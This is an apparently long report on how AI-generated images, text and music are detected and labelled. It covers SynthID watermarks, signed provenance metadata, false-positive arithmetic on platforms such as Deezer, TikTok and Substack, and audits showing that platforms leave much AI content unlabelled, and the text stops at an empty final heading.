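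Gowal and colleagues tested the version of the SynthID image watermark that Google offers to partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marked pictures when the strength of each alteration varied at random. At the harshest settings it found 99.72%, while the next-best system found 83.37%. When several harsh alterations were combined, it found 98.06%.

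These figures come from Google and describe a laboratory test of the partner version. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no published accuracy rates for the public detector, whose help page says only that it can flag unmarked content in very rare cases. On a large platform, even a 0.1% error rate would produce many wrong flags, such as 990 among 990,000 human-made pictures. If the detector also flagged 10,000 marked AI pictures, 91% of its flags would be right.

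### Checking a signature

When an AI tool saves a picture with signed metadata, it writes a record of how it made the picture and computes a fingerprint of the image data, a short code that changes if the data change. It signs both with a private key that only the company behind the tool holds. To check the picture, software recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. It also uses the company's public key to confirm that the matching private key made the signature, and looks up the signer in a list of trusted issuers. These checks involve no score or threshold.

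Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key in any realistic amount of time, so a photograph will not get one by accident. Any error has to come from the signer, such as a stolen key or a false entry in the record. But signed metadata is fragile. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading or downloading a file can remove the metadata, and that resizing it or changing its format can break the metadata.

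### Who marks and who can check

Google introduced its SynthID watermark in August 2023 for a small group of customers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025, and more than 100 billion images and videos plus 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. The total had passed 180 billion items by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The share of AI content that carries a mark can't be calculated from these totals, because nobody counts the unmarked content.

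In early October 2026, Google opened its detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo reports that it checks images, video and audio, and that people make about a million verification requests a day across Google's products. Companies' tools generally recognise only their own output, but Google's also covers output from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. According to its page, the detector "is not a general AI detector".

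Marks in text are newer and harder for outsiders to check. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID to mark text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026. In October, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU. Editing can weaken this watermark, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and is giving researchers access to its detector first.

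Google's staff have been unsure which of its text is watermarked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a game developer asked whether the text he buys from Google has a watermark. A representative said no, then later corrected the answer to yes. Another reply confirmed that the public has no tool to check such text. A teacher therefore can't use the watermark to find out whether Gemini wrote an essay, however well it works.

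### Why a missing mark says little

Detection through marks works only if several steps succeed. Suppose, as an invented but not extreme example, that 60% of AI content comes from systems that mark it, 70% of the marks survive uploading, and a checking tool reads 95% of those that survive. The tool would then catch 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 40%, of AI content.

If 30% of 1,000 posts are AI-made and wrong flags are rare enough to ignore, the results look like this:

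| | AI-made | Human-made | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| No mark found | 180 | 700 | 880 |
| All | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 posts without a mark, 180 are AI-made, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a post is AI-made only from 30% to about 20%. On an account where 90% of the posts are AI-made, a post without a mark would still have an 84% chance of being AI-made. A missing mark therefore barely changes the reader's estimate, although finding one is close to proof that the content passed through a marking system.

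A detector that read every surviving mark would raise the share caught only from 40% to 42%. With the current detector, the share would be 57% if all marks survived uploading, or about 67% if all AI systems marked their output. Getting all systems to mark their output is the hardest of these changes, because many people run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are difficult to enforce on such models.

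The 40% is also an average across users. Someone making a birthday card uses whatever tool is at hand, but someone faking evidence of a crime can look for one that leaves no mark. If only 10% of deceptive content came from marking systems, the same chain would catch less than 7% of it, and marks would be missing most often from the content readers most want to know about.

Companies increasingly explain in their tools that the lack of a detected watermark or metadata does not prove that content was made without AI. OpenAI's tool gives no conclusion when it finds neither. Google's help page says that "not detected" does not entirely rule out AI.

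### Testing the checking tools

In August 2026, new laws in California and the EU began requiring AI companies to make their output detectable. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, then tested the available tools. They chose 13 companies whose products had enough visitors to fall under California's law: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

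Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool. Among those that did, only one had a tool that correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

The public had no way to check pictures from the seven companies without a tool, even if every picture carried a mark. The result for the other companies is less clear, because a tool would fail this standard whether it missed one image in twenty or half of them. Still, recognising its own company's pictures is the easiest task for such a tool, and the laboratory rates of over 99% for SynthID would lead people to expect few misses. Since the test, Google has opened its portal to the public, and other companies may have added tools.

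### Lost, removed and copied marks

Marks disappear through ordinary use, but some people also remove them deliberately, and others try to copy them onto content the AI system never made. Removing a mark lets a fake pass as real, while copying one can make a genuine photograph look AI-made, which would help anyone the photograph embarrasses. Gowal and colleagues treat both as central threats and say that perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

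A false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 applies to people who know nothing about the watermark and write as they normally would. It doesn't limit how often a determined person can copy the watermark onto someone else's work. The low rate could even make things worse for the victim, because a moderator who trusts it will find her denial hard to believe.

Developers reply that several layers are harder to defeat than one. OpenAI adds both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark to its pictures, and argues that this makes the record of origin "more resilient than either layer would be on its own". Metadata can record who made a file and how, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta also combines the two.

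The gain from combining signed metadata with a watermark depends on how often both are lost from the same content. Suppose that metadata survives uploading 30% of the time, and the watermark 70% as before. If the losses are independent, at least one of them survives 79% of the time, and the share of AI content caught rises from 40% to 45%. If metadata survives only where the watermark does, the share stays at 40%. Adding more layers doesn't help catch content from systems that use none of them.

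Layers can also protect people from copied marks if the checker requires the layers to agree. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of each picture a company's system generates, and accepting a watermark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. A photograph with a planted mark would fail the fingerprint check, because the company never generated it. The database is costly, and accidental matches become more common as it grows, so a company might keep fingerprints only for a limited time, but then it couldn't confirm its older pictures.

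## Estimates of wrong flags across a whole platform

Only some AI content carries marks, so a platform that wants to label the rest has to run a classifier on every upload. How often the classifier's flags would be right depends partly on the base rate, the share of content that is AI-generated. Researchers now have good estimates of the base rate for web pages, and one music service publishes its own figure. Social networks are much harder to measure from outside.

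### How much of the web is AI-made

Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of AI text on the web from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that software builds by following links. The pages came from about 506,000 websites and 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the most prominent sites, so they sorted websites into six tiers by how many links they attract, sampled from every tier, and weighted the results to represent the whole archive. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

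In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied a great deal between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
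| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most-linked websites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked websites | 27.5% |

Most of these gaps remained when the researchers compared pages of similar length, language and prominence. A page counts as AI text here even if a person wrote it and a chatbot only revised it, so the share that AI wrote from scratch must be smaller than 24%. Newspapers had less AI text than the average web page. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers.

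None of this covers social media. Common Crawl can't reach posts behind a login or inside an app, and most single posts and comments are too short for the study's detectors. Any base rate for a social feed is therefore an assumption, and 24% is not a safe one. People who post holiday photos have less reason to use AI than people who build websites to attract search traffic, though some feeds may well contain more AI content.

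### From a flagged share to a true share

Visokay and colleagues could not simply count flags, because their main detector, a free, downloadable version of Pangram, makes many mistakes on real pages. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, instead of the 1% rate set on benchmark texts, and 28.5% of old pages that mix English with another language. The researchers counted all of these flags as errors.

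To check whether the free detector had found early machine-written spam, Pangram's commercial detector was run on 20,100 of the old pages. The free version had flagged 1,593 of them. The commercial one flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. Although both detectors come from the same company, their false positive rates on these pages were about 8% and 0.01%.

When the error rates are known, a standard formula from disease surveys, the Rogan-Gladen correction, turns the share of flagged items into an estimate of the true share. A detector's flags are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

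flagged share = (true share × sensitivity) + ((1 − true share) × false positive rate)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the free detector flags 25% of a set of English pages. Its false positive rate on such pages is 4.5%, and its sensitivity on benchmarks it was not trained on is about 72.5%. The estimated share of AI pages is then (0.25 − 0.045) ÷ (0.725 − 0.045), or 30%. This is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. If it flagged 40% of a set of mixed-language pages, where its false positive rate is 28.5%, the estimate would be 26%. Using the benchmark false positive rate of 1% instead would give 55%.

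The correction is most sensitive to errors in the false positive rate where AI content is rare. If the detector flags 6% of pages and its false positive rate is 4.5%, about 2.2% of the pages are AI-made. If the false positive rate is really 5.5%, the estimate drops to 0.7%. That one-point error is smaller than the gap between the benchmark and the real web.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, estimating error rates separately for combinations of language, length, type of address and number of links, and carrying the uncertainty in those rates into the final figures. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but in the fitted model its sensitivity on web pages was about equal to its false positive rate. This makes the denominator close to zero, so the number of flags is almost useless for estimating the number of AI pages. The 24% estimate therefore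 depends mainly on the free version of Pangram.

The sensitivity is also less certain than the false positive rate. Old web pages show how often a detector wrongly flags human work, but no collection of recent web pages comes with a reliable record of which ones AI wrote. The researchers therefore took sensitivity from benchmarks. They excluded texts the detector had trained on, because including them would have inflated the sensitivity and lowered the estimated share of AI pages by about a fifth. For languages other than English, they had only one benchmark, with machine text from 2023. The detector caught 36% of that text, while the commercial version caught 71%. If the detector flagged 6% of some non-English pages and had no false positives, a sensitivity of 36% would imply that about 17% were AI-made, and a sensitivity of 50% would imply 12%.

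A corrected share describes a group of pages and can't be used to tell which ones AI wrote. On English-only pages, with a third of them AI-made, about 89% of the free detector's flags would be right. On mixed-language pages, a fifth of which contain AI text, only about 39% would be right. A small business with a bilingual website could reasonably object to a label from this detector, even if the national or global estimate is sound.

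### Deezer, where AI makes half the uploads

Deezer, a French music streaming service, began counting AI tracks in January 2025, when they made up roughly 10% of daily uploads (The Next Web, *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026). In early June 2026, Deezer (2026) reported receiving nearly 75,000 AI tracks a day, more than 44% of all uploads. By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and AI tracks made up more than half of new music on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

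Deezer's detector looks for inaudible traces that particular generators leave in a recording. According to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would correctly flag about 89,800 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human ones, so more than 99.9% of its flags would be right. At that daily volume, it would wrongly flag at most about 3,300 human tracks a year.

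If the false positive rate were really 1%, Deezer would wrongly flag 900 tracks a day, or nearly 330,000 a year. Because the base rate of AI tracks is high, 99% of its flags would still be right, and correcting for detector errors would lower a flagged share of 50% only to 49.6%. The errors would therefore matter much less for the company's statistics than for the musicians whose tracks were wrongly flagged.

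The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from Deezer, which sells the detector to other companies. Its researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) were more cautious in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*. They trained classifiers on real recordings and artificial reconstructions of them and reached 99.8% accuracy, but stressed that a good test score is not enough, because people can alter the audio and new generators may leave different traces.

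Such a low rate is also hard to verify. A tester would need about 30,000 human tracks without a single wrong flag to be fairly sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and some of those tracks may not be human. *IncrementDET* (2026), a paper on keeping music detectors up to date, reports that some accounts in a supposedly human collection had probably uploaded AI-generated tracks, judging by release dates, templated titles, and the accounts' other uploads. If ten AI tracks slipped into a collection of 30,000, a detector that correctly flagged all ten would appear to have a false positive rate more than three times the one Deezer reports. Raising the threshold to lower that apparent rate would make the detector miss more AI music. Using only recordings from before AI music existed avoids the problem, but they may not resemble what musicians upload now.

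Deezer labels whole albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors further. This can help if the detector has many tracks to compare, but by October Deezer had detected 42 million AI tracks and tagged 14 million albums, or only about three tracks per album. Labeling by album gives little protection to a musician who releases one song at a time.

The 42 million is also more than the daily figures would produce. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, which leaves nearly 29 million for the first eight months of 2026. That is about 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 it reports receiving. Deezer may also have scanned music already in its catalogue. If so, it scanned many more human recordings than the upload figures suggest, and scanning a back catalogue of 100 million human tracks once could produce up to 10,000 wrong flags.

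Deezer leaves flagged tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and it will soon let listeners remove them from search results. In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. A wrongly flagged song by a little-known artist could lose the recommendations that would have brought it listeners, and then be deleted because nobody streamed it. Listeners are unlikely to notice the mistake. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos, 97% of participants could not tell two AI songs from a real one.

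The base rate also depends on whether one counts uploads or listening. On Deezer, AI tracks may be half of uploads, but they account for only 1% to 3% of listening. For a listener who checks songs as they play, the base rate could therefore be as low as in the example of a million posts, where half the flags were wrong. With Deezer's reported false positive rate, though, 99% of flags would still be right.

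### Error rates from moderation reports

Social networks already make far more automated decisions than Deezer does. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions and requires large platforms to publish regular reports on what they remove. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, and its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. TikTok reported that those automated decisions were 97.6% accurate.

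On those figures, about 2.5 million of the systems' roughly 105 million removals were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. The accuracy figure is a positive predictive value, the share of removals that were right. The false positive rate would be the share of acceptable posts that TikTok removed, and calculating it requires the total number of acceptable posts. If people in the EU posted 100 million acceptable videos and comments a day, the false positive rate would be about 1 in 7,000.

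For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%, which implies about 220,000 mistakes. The number of mistakes rose about elevenfold in six months, but much of the increase may be because TikTok changed what it counted. The later total included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Short comments give software little context, which might also explain some of the drop in accuracy.

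These systems enforce rules on matters such as regulated goods and fraud. A reviewer can usually see whether a video advertises a forbidden product, but often can't tell whether AI made a realistic photograph. An AI-content detector with the same reported accuracy would therefore be harder to check, and its mistakes would be harder to correct.

Figures on reversed decisions are even less useful for estimating errors. Online platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That averages about 68,000 a day, but it omits wrong decisions that nobody challenged. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 cases. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (eucrim) reports that these bodies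 overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People who go to that trouble probably have unusually strong cases, so the 52% doesn't show how many ordinary decisions are wrong.

### A platform with 100 million human posts a day

If people publish 100 million human-written posts on a platform every day, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 10,000 of them daily (100,000,000 × 0.0001). The 100 million figure is an assumption, but it is plausible for a network with a billion daily users, since it requires only one post from every tenth user.

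If AI posts make up 1% of the total, there are about 1.01 million of them alongside the 100 million human ones. A classifier with 95% sensitivity catches about 960,000 of them, so about 99% of its 970,000 flags are correct. The table repeats this calculation for three false positive rates and three base rates.

| | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags per day | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
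| Flags that are right, if 1% of posts are AI-made | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| Flags that are right, if 10% are AI-made | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Flags that are right, if 50% are AI-made | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The low base rate is a guess for a feed where most people post about their own lives. The middle one is close to the estimates for newspapers and the most-linked websites, and the high one matches the rate for Deezer's uploads.

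The number of wrong flags is the same at every base rate because the number of human posts is fixed. All platforms together reversed an average of 68,000 decisions a day in the EU. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the platform would wrongly flag more posts than that each day, though the EU figure covers only part of the world.

Sensitivity matters much less. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the platform would wrongly flag 100,000 posts a day whether it caught 40% or 95% of AI posts. If 1% of posts were AI-generated, lowering sensitivity from 95% to 40% would reduce the share of correct flags from 91% to 80%.

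The false positive rate affects the results most, and measured rates span almost the whole table and beyond. The commercial version of Pangram wrongly flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, which supports the 0.01% column, although the true rate could be as high as 0.04%, or 40,000 wrong flags a day. Pangram paid for the detector's use in that study but had no say in the research. The free version wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages, which would mean 4.5 million wrong flags a day. On reviews of fewer than 50 words, the length of many social media posts, Jabarian and Imas found rates of about 2% to 3% for the best detectors. Those rates would mean two to three million wrong flags a day, but they come from only about 160 passages. For pictures and video, the rate varies so much with the test collection that any column could be too optimistic.

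A platform could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. It knows how many posts it receives, and it could run a detector on its own posts from before 2022, as Visokay and colleagues did with web pages. If the detector flagged 300 of a million old posts, its false positive rate on them would be 0.03%. The platform could then use the correction to estimate how much AI content its users post now.

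### What the appeals would cost

Reviewing appeals takes staff time, and published figures on how many people would challenge an AI label are hard to find. The following numbers are invented. Suppose one in five people with a wrong flag appeals, and so does one in a hundred people with a correct flag, because they disagree with the definition of AI-made content or hope the reviewer will remove the label anyway. Each review takes five minutes, and a reviewer costs $20 an hour, so one appeal costs about $1.67.

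| Yearly cost of appeals | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of posts are AI-made | $128 million | $18 million | $7 million |
| 10% are AI-made | $186 million | $76 million | $65 million |
| 50% are AI-made | $700 million | $590 million | $579 million |

A better detector greatly reduces reviewers' workload when AI posts are rare, but hardly reduces it when they are common, because nearly all the appeals then come from people whose posts the detector flagged correctly. In the bottom right corner, reviewers would receive 952,000 appeals a day, and only 2,000 of them would concern a wrong flag.

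Finding those 2,000 human posts is difficult. If reviewers were right 99% of the time, which is generous for judging whether AI made something, they would clear 1,980 of them but also clear 9,500 AI posts by mistake. More than four-fifths of the reversals would then be errors. A journalist who read that the platform had reversed 11,480 labels a day might conclude that its detector was bad, although only about a sixth of those labels had been wrong.

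The platform could save money by making appeals harder, for example by asking for an original camera file. This would deter many people who have no such file because AI made their picture, but it would also shut out people whose phones saved only a compressed copy. People who write their posts directly in the app would have no earlier version to send.

### Estimates for universities

Vanderbilt's estimate of 750 wrongly flagged papers uses the same multiplication as the table, with 75,000 papers and a 1% false positive rate. Northern Illinois University, in a guide for its teachers, applies the same calculation to the whole United States. It assumes that each of 2.235 million first-year students writes ten essays, which gives 22.35 million essays and 223,500 wrong flags a year.

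Vanderbilt used an actual count of papers, while the national estimate multiplies a count of students by an assumed number of essays and assumes that teachers run every essay through a detector. Both estimates treat all the writing as human work. If students had used AI to write 30% of the essays, the national estimate would fall to about 156,000. The false positive rate has a larger effect, and it varies with the detector and with what a school counts as a flag. Isley and colleagues found the rates below on admissions essays written before ChatGPT.

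| What counts as a flag | False positive rate | Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers | 22.35 million first-year essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 75–225 | 22,000–67,000 |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.0–1.6% | 750–1,200 | 224,000–358,000 |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0–75 | 0–22,000 |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 1,050–2,100 | 313,000–626,000 |

Applicants to a master's program write differently from first-year students, so these rates are only a rough guide. The Northern Illinois guide also cites a test by Bloomberg journalists, who ran 500 essays written before generative AI through GPTZero and Copyleaks and found false positive rates of 1% to 2%. A 1% rate is five essays out of 500, which a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 2.3% could easily produce. Over that range, the national estimate of wrong flags is between about 70,000 and 520,000.

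Neither calculation gives the chance that a particular flag is right. If Vanderbilt's students had written every paper themselves, all 750 flags would have been wrong. If AI had written 10% of the papers and the detector had caught 95% of those, it would have flagged 7,125 AI papers and 675 human ones, so 91% of its flags would have been right.

A flag becomes an accusation only when a teacher acts on it, so the 223,500 flags would probably lead to fewer accusations than that, although the Northern Illinois guide calls them "a lot of false accusations". Some teachers would look at the score and do nothing, and others would ask to see a draft. The number of students flagged would also be slightly smaller than the number of flags. If each student submits ten essays and errors are independent, about 9.6% of students, or 214,000, would have at least one wrong flag in the year. A university that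 opened a case after every flag would therefore investigate almost a tenth of its honest first-year students that year.

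## Audits of the labels platforms apply

The totals of wrong flags above are estimates, because only a platform can see all its posts and labels. Outsiders can still upload AI-made pictures and see which get a label. Indicator has done this twice, and both times platforms left much of the material unlabelled, although it came from well-known AI tools. Testing how often platforms label human work as AI is harder. The evidence is mainly complaints, a mistake that Meta had to correct, and writers' experiments with the detector Substack uses.

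### What companies promised and what auditors found

Indicator collected statements from 2024 in which Meta, LinkedIn and Google each said they would help users recognise AI content. In February, Nick Clegg of Meta said it was important for people to know when photorealistic content "has been created using AI". In May, LinkedIn's Patrick Corrigan said the company wanted everyone to be able to "accurately identify AI-generated images and video". In September, Google's Laurie Richardson spoke of helping people understand how content "was created and modified over time". Corrigan's standard is the highest, because people can identify AI images accurately only if nearly all of them carry a label. Google could meet Richardson's standard with an information page, even if few people opened it.

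Indicator published its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only AI videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and described labelling as a work in progress.

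In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but none labelled more than 67%. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, then described which generators' content each platform had recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Recognised OpenAI's content | Recognised Google's | Recognised Meta's |
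|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | yes | yes | no |
| Pinterest | 67% | yes | no | yes |
| YouTube | about 50% | yes | unclear | no |
| TikTok | about 33% | unclear | unclear | no |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | apparently not | apparently not | some |

### Why the labels were missing

An AI tool has two places to record that it made a picture. One is an ordinary metadata field called Digital Source Type, stored alongside details such as the photographer's name. The other is the signed C2PA record. Meta writes only the ordinary field, although it is on C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI and Google write the signed record, but use different versions of it.

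The platforms differ just as much in what they read. LinkedIn looks for the signed record and ignores the ordinary field, while Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but it can't process the more complex record that Google writes. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each missed the content from one of the three companies. If each company supplied a third of the files, that would produce the 67% that both platforms scored. On the same assumption, YouTube recognised only about half of the content from its owner, Google.

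The scores therefore depend heavily on which generators the auditor chose. LinkedIn would have scored 100% on OpenAI and Google files alone and zero on Meta files alone. The improvement since October is also partly due to Google adding C2PA records more consistently. LinkedIn's 67% score is not an estimate of the share of all AI content on the platform that carries a label.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of record. If Meta, Google and OpenAI did so, LinkedIn and Pinterest could recognise all the files in a test like Indicator's without changing their own systems. The ordinary field has no signature, though, so anyone with free software can delete it or add it to a genuine photograph.

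The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared, possibly because some apps save a new copy of a file before sending it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read provenance data for internal purposes without displaying it. When no label appears, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the platform failed to detect AI content or detected it and didn't disclose it.

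The people Indicator interviewed disagreed about how much technical difficulty was to blame. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said platforms had the talent to use the standard immediately and lacked only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI said there might be real obstacles and asked companies to specify them. Three platforms recognised everything from OpenAI, which suggests the obstacles are modest, at least for files in a simple format.

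These audits test the easiest case, because the files came from large companies that mark their output and the auditor was not trying to hide anything. Much AI content carries no mark. If 60% of all AI content came from systems that mark their output, as in the earlier invented example, a platform that labelled that content as often as LinkedIn did in March would label about 40% of the total. At Instagram's rate, it would label about 9%.

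Straight Arrow News' *Substack's new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* cites a Reuters report that Meta's detection feature missed more than half of the images from Meta's generator. Indicator's result would be similar if a third of its 105 Instagram images came from Meta's generator and all 15 labels went to those, because Instagram would then have missed 20 of 35, or 57%.

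### When a correct marker produces a misleading label

Meta's "Made with AI" label had the opposite problem in 2024. Shortly after its launch, the label appeared on a photograph of Mount Fuji that the Australian photographer Peter Yan had taken himself. He had removed a rubbish bin from the picture with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. Photoshop recorded the edit in the file, and Meta's system detected that record. The newsletter Agents of Influence, in *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?*, calls the label technically correct because AI had played a part, but most people took it to mean that AI had generated the picture.

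The system had correctly detected what was in Yan's file, so a more accurate detector would not have helped Yan. Meta reworded the label and, for content that AI had only edited, moved it into a menu, so people scrolling past Yan's picture today would presumably see no label.

Viewers would also see no label on a genuine photograph of a demonstration if someone had used the same tool to put a weapon in a protester's hand. The marker records that AI edited the picture but not how much the edit matters. Even if it named the operation, removing a bin and removing a person would be recorded the same way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the test is whether an edit changes what the photo conveys, which software can't determine from metadata. Meta's change protects photographers from a damaging label but makes the warning about serious forgeries less visible.

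Artists have complained that Pinterest labels their hand-made work as AI, but no published audit appears to have tested this by uploading human art. Indicator posted only AI-made items, so its two audits did not measure false labels, and a platform that labelled every post as AI would have scored perfectly in both. Pinterest's good results could come from reading more kinds of metadata, as the March findings suggest, or partly from a detector that also flags human-made art.

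An auditor could upload human work to check for wrong labels, but would need a great deal of it. If platforms wrongly labelled 1 human-made picture in 10,000, Indicator would have had a 95% chance of seeing no wrong label on 516 such pictures. A few dozen uploads are enough to show that a platform misses two-thirds of AI posts.

An audit's results also depend on which human-made pictures it includes. An old holiday photo carries no AI marker, so it would pass on any platform that relies on metadata, even one that treats photographers like Yan badly. A useful test would include the same photograph untouched, cleaned up with AI noise reduction, and with an object removed. For a platform that also runs classifiers, the test would need digital paintings whose artists had kept their working files.

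### Substack's scan button

Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers run the AI detector Pangram on posts, comments, replies and short messages called notes, provided that the text is longer than 100 words and appeared after the feature launched. Pangram returns a percentage that only the person who asked for it can see. *Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026), by Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, introduced the feature on 21 July. "Claudefishing" is his word for leading readers to give their attention to text with no human thought behind it.

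Writers can run Pangram on their drafts, add a "How I make this" statement, and report and remove scans they believe are mistaken. They can also disable scanning, but only one post or note at a time. In *This is the Line*, haverin, who is open about using AI, complains that there is no switch for a whole newsletter. Readers who try to scan a disabled post see the notice "AI detection unavailable". Some will take that as an admission of using AI, although writers may also opt out because they fear being wrongly flagged.

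Reactions were divided. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) quotes a reader who visits the site every day for its human content, and a writer who uses AI but supplies the memories, opinions and final judgement herself. The writer objected to correct flags as much as to wrong ones. A perfect detector would still flag her posts, and many readers would conclude that she had put little thought into them. Best acknowledges that Pangram can assess only the text, not the care behind it, so he also offers the statement.

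### How rare are Pangram's wrong flags?

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, puts the false positive rate at roughly 1 in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's Brittle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer, who tested Pangram two days before Substack's announcement, cites two figures from the company, 0.19% overall and about 1 in 10,000 for academic essays. The difference matters on Substack, where readers can scan a 101-word comment. In 100,000 human-written texts, the lower rate would produce 10 wrong flags and the higher rate 190.

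Several people have tested Pangram on writing that they had good reason to think was human, and none of them found a wrong flag:

- Epoch AI, a research group, used 495 human passages.
- Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, used 278 student responses from before ChatGPT.
- Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports a test by the blogger Cremieux on 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024.
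- Requarth, in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, describes a Brussels study of 40 master's theses by non-native speakers of English.

Together these make 963 texts without a mistake, which is strong evidence that the error rate on such writing is below about 0.3%. Both of Pangram's figures fit this result, so it doesn't show which is more accurate. The theses were also long, and nobody appears to have published a similar test on Substack comments or notes of 100 to 200 words.

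Most flags on Substack are probably right, even if a false positive rate of 0.19% is too optimistic. In July, Pangram estimated that AI had written or helped write 21.9% of posts there, according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the scan. If the detector catches 95% of those posts, 99% of its flags are right at a false positive rate of 0.19%. At 2.5%, about the rate Jabarian and Imas found on the shortest restaurant reviews, 91% would be right. The 21.9% estimate comes from the same detector, but correcting it for a 2.5% false positive rate lowers it only to about 21%.

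None of this helps writers who never use AI, since any flag they get is wrong. deBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT came out. At a false positive rate of 0.19%, he should expect about two wrong flags, and at 1 in 10,000 he has an 11% chance of getting at least one. He then counts by paragraph, and at about 15 per post he has about 18,000, so even the lower rate would produce nearly two wrong flags.

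That calculation applies a rate for whole documents to single paragraphs. Detectors make more mistakes on short texts, so checking all 18,000 paragraphs would probably produce more than two wrong flags. Substack's button scans the whole post, but anyone with a grudge can paste paragraphs into Pangram's own site, which accepts passages of 50 words, until it flags one as AI.

### A passage and the essay that contains it

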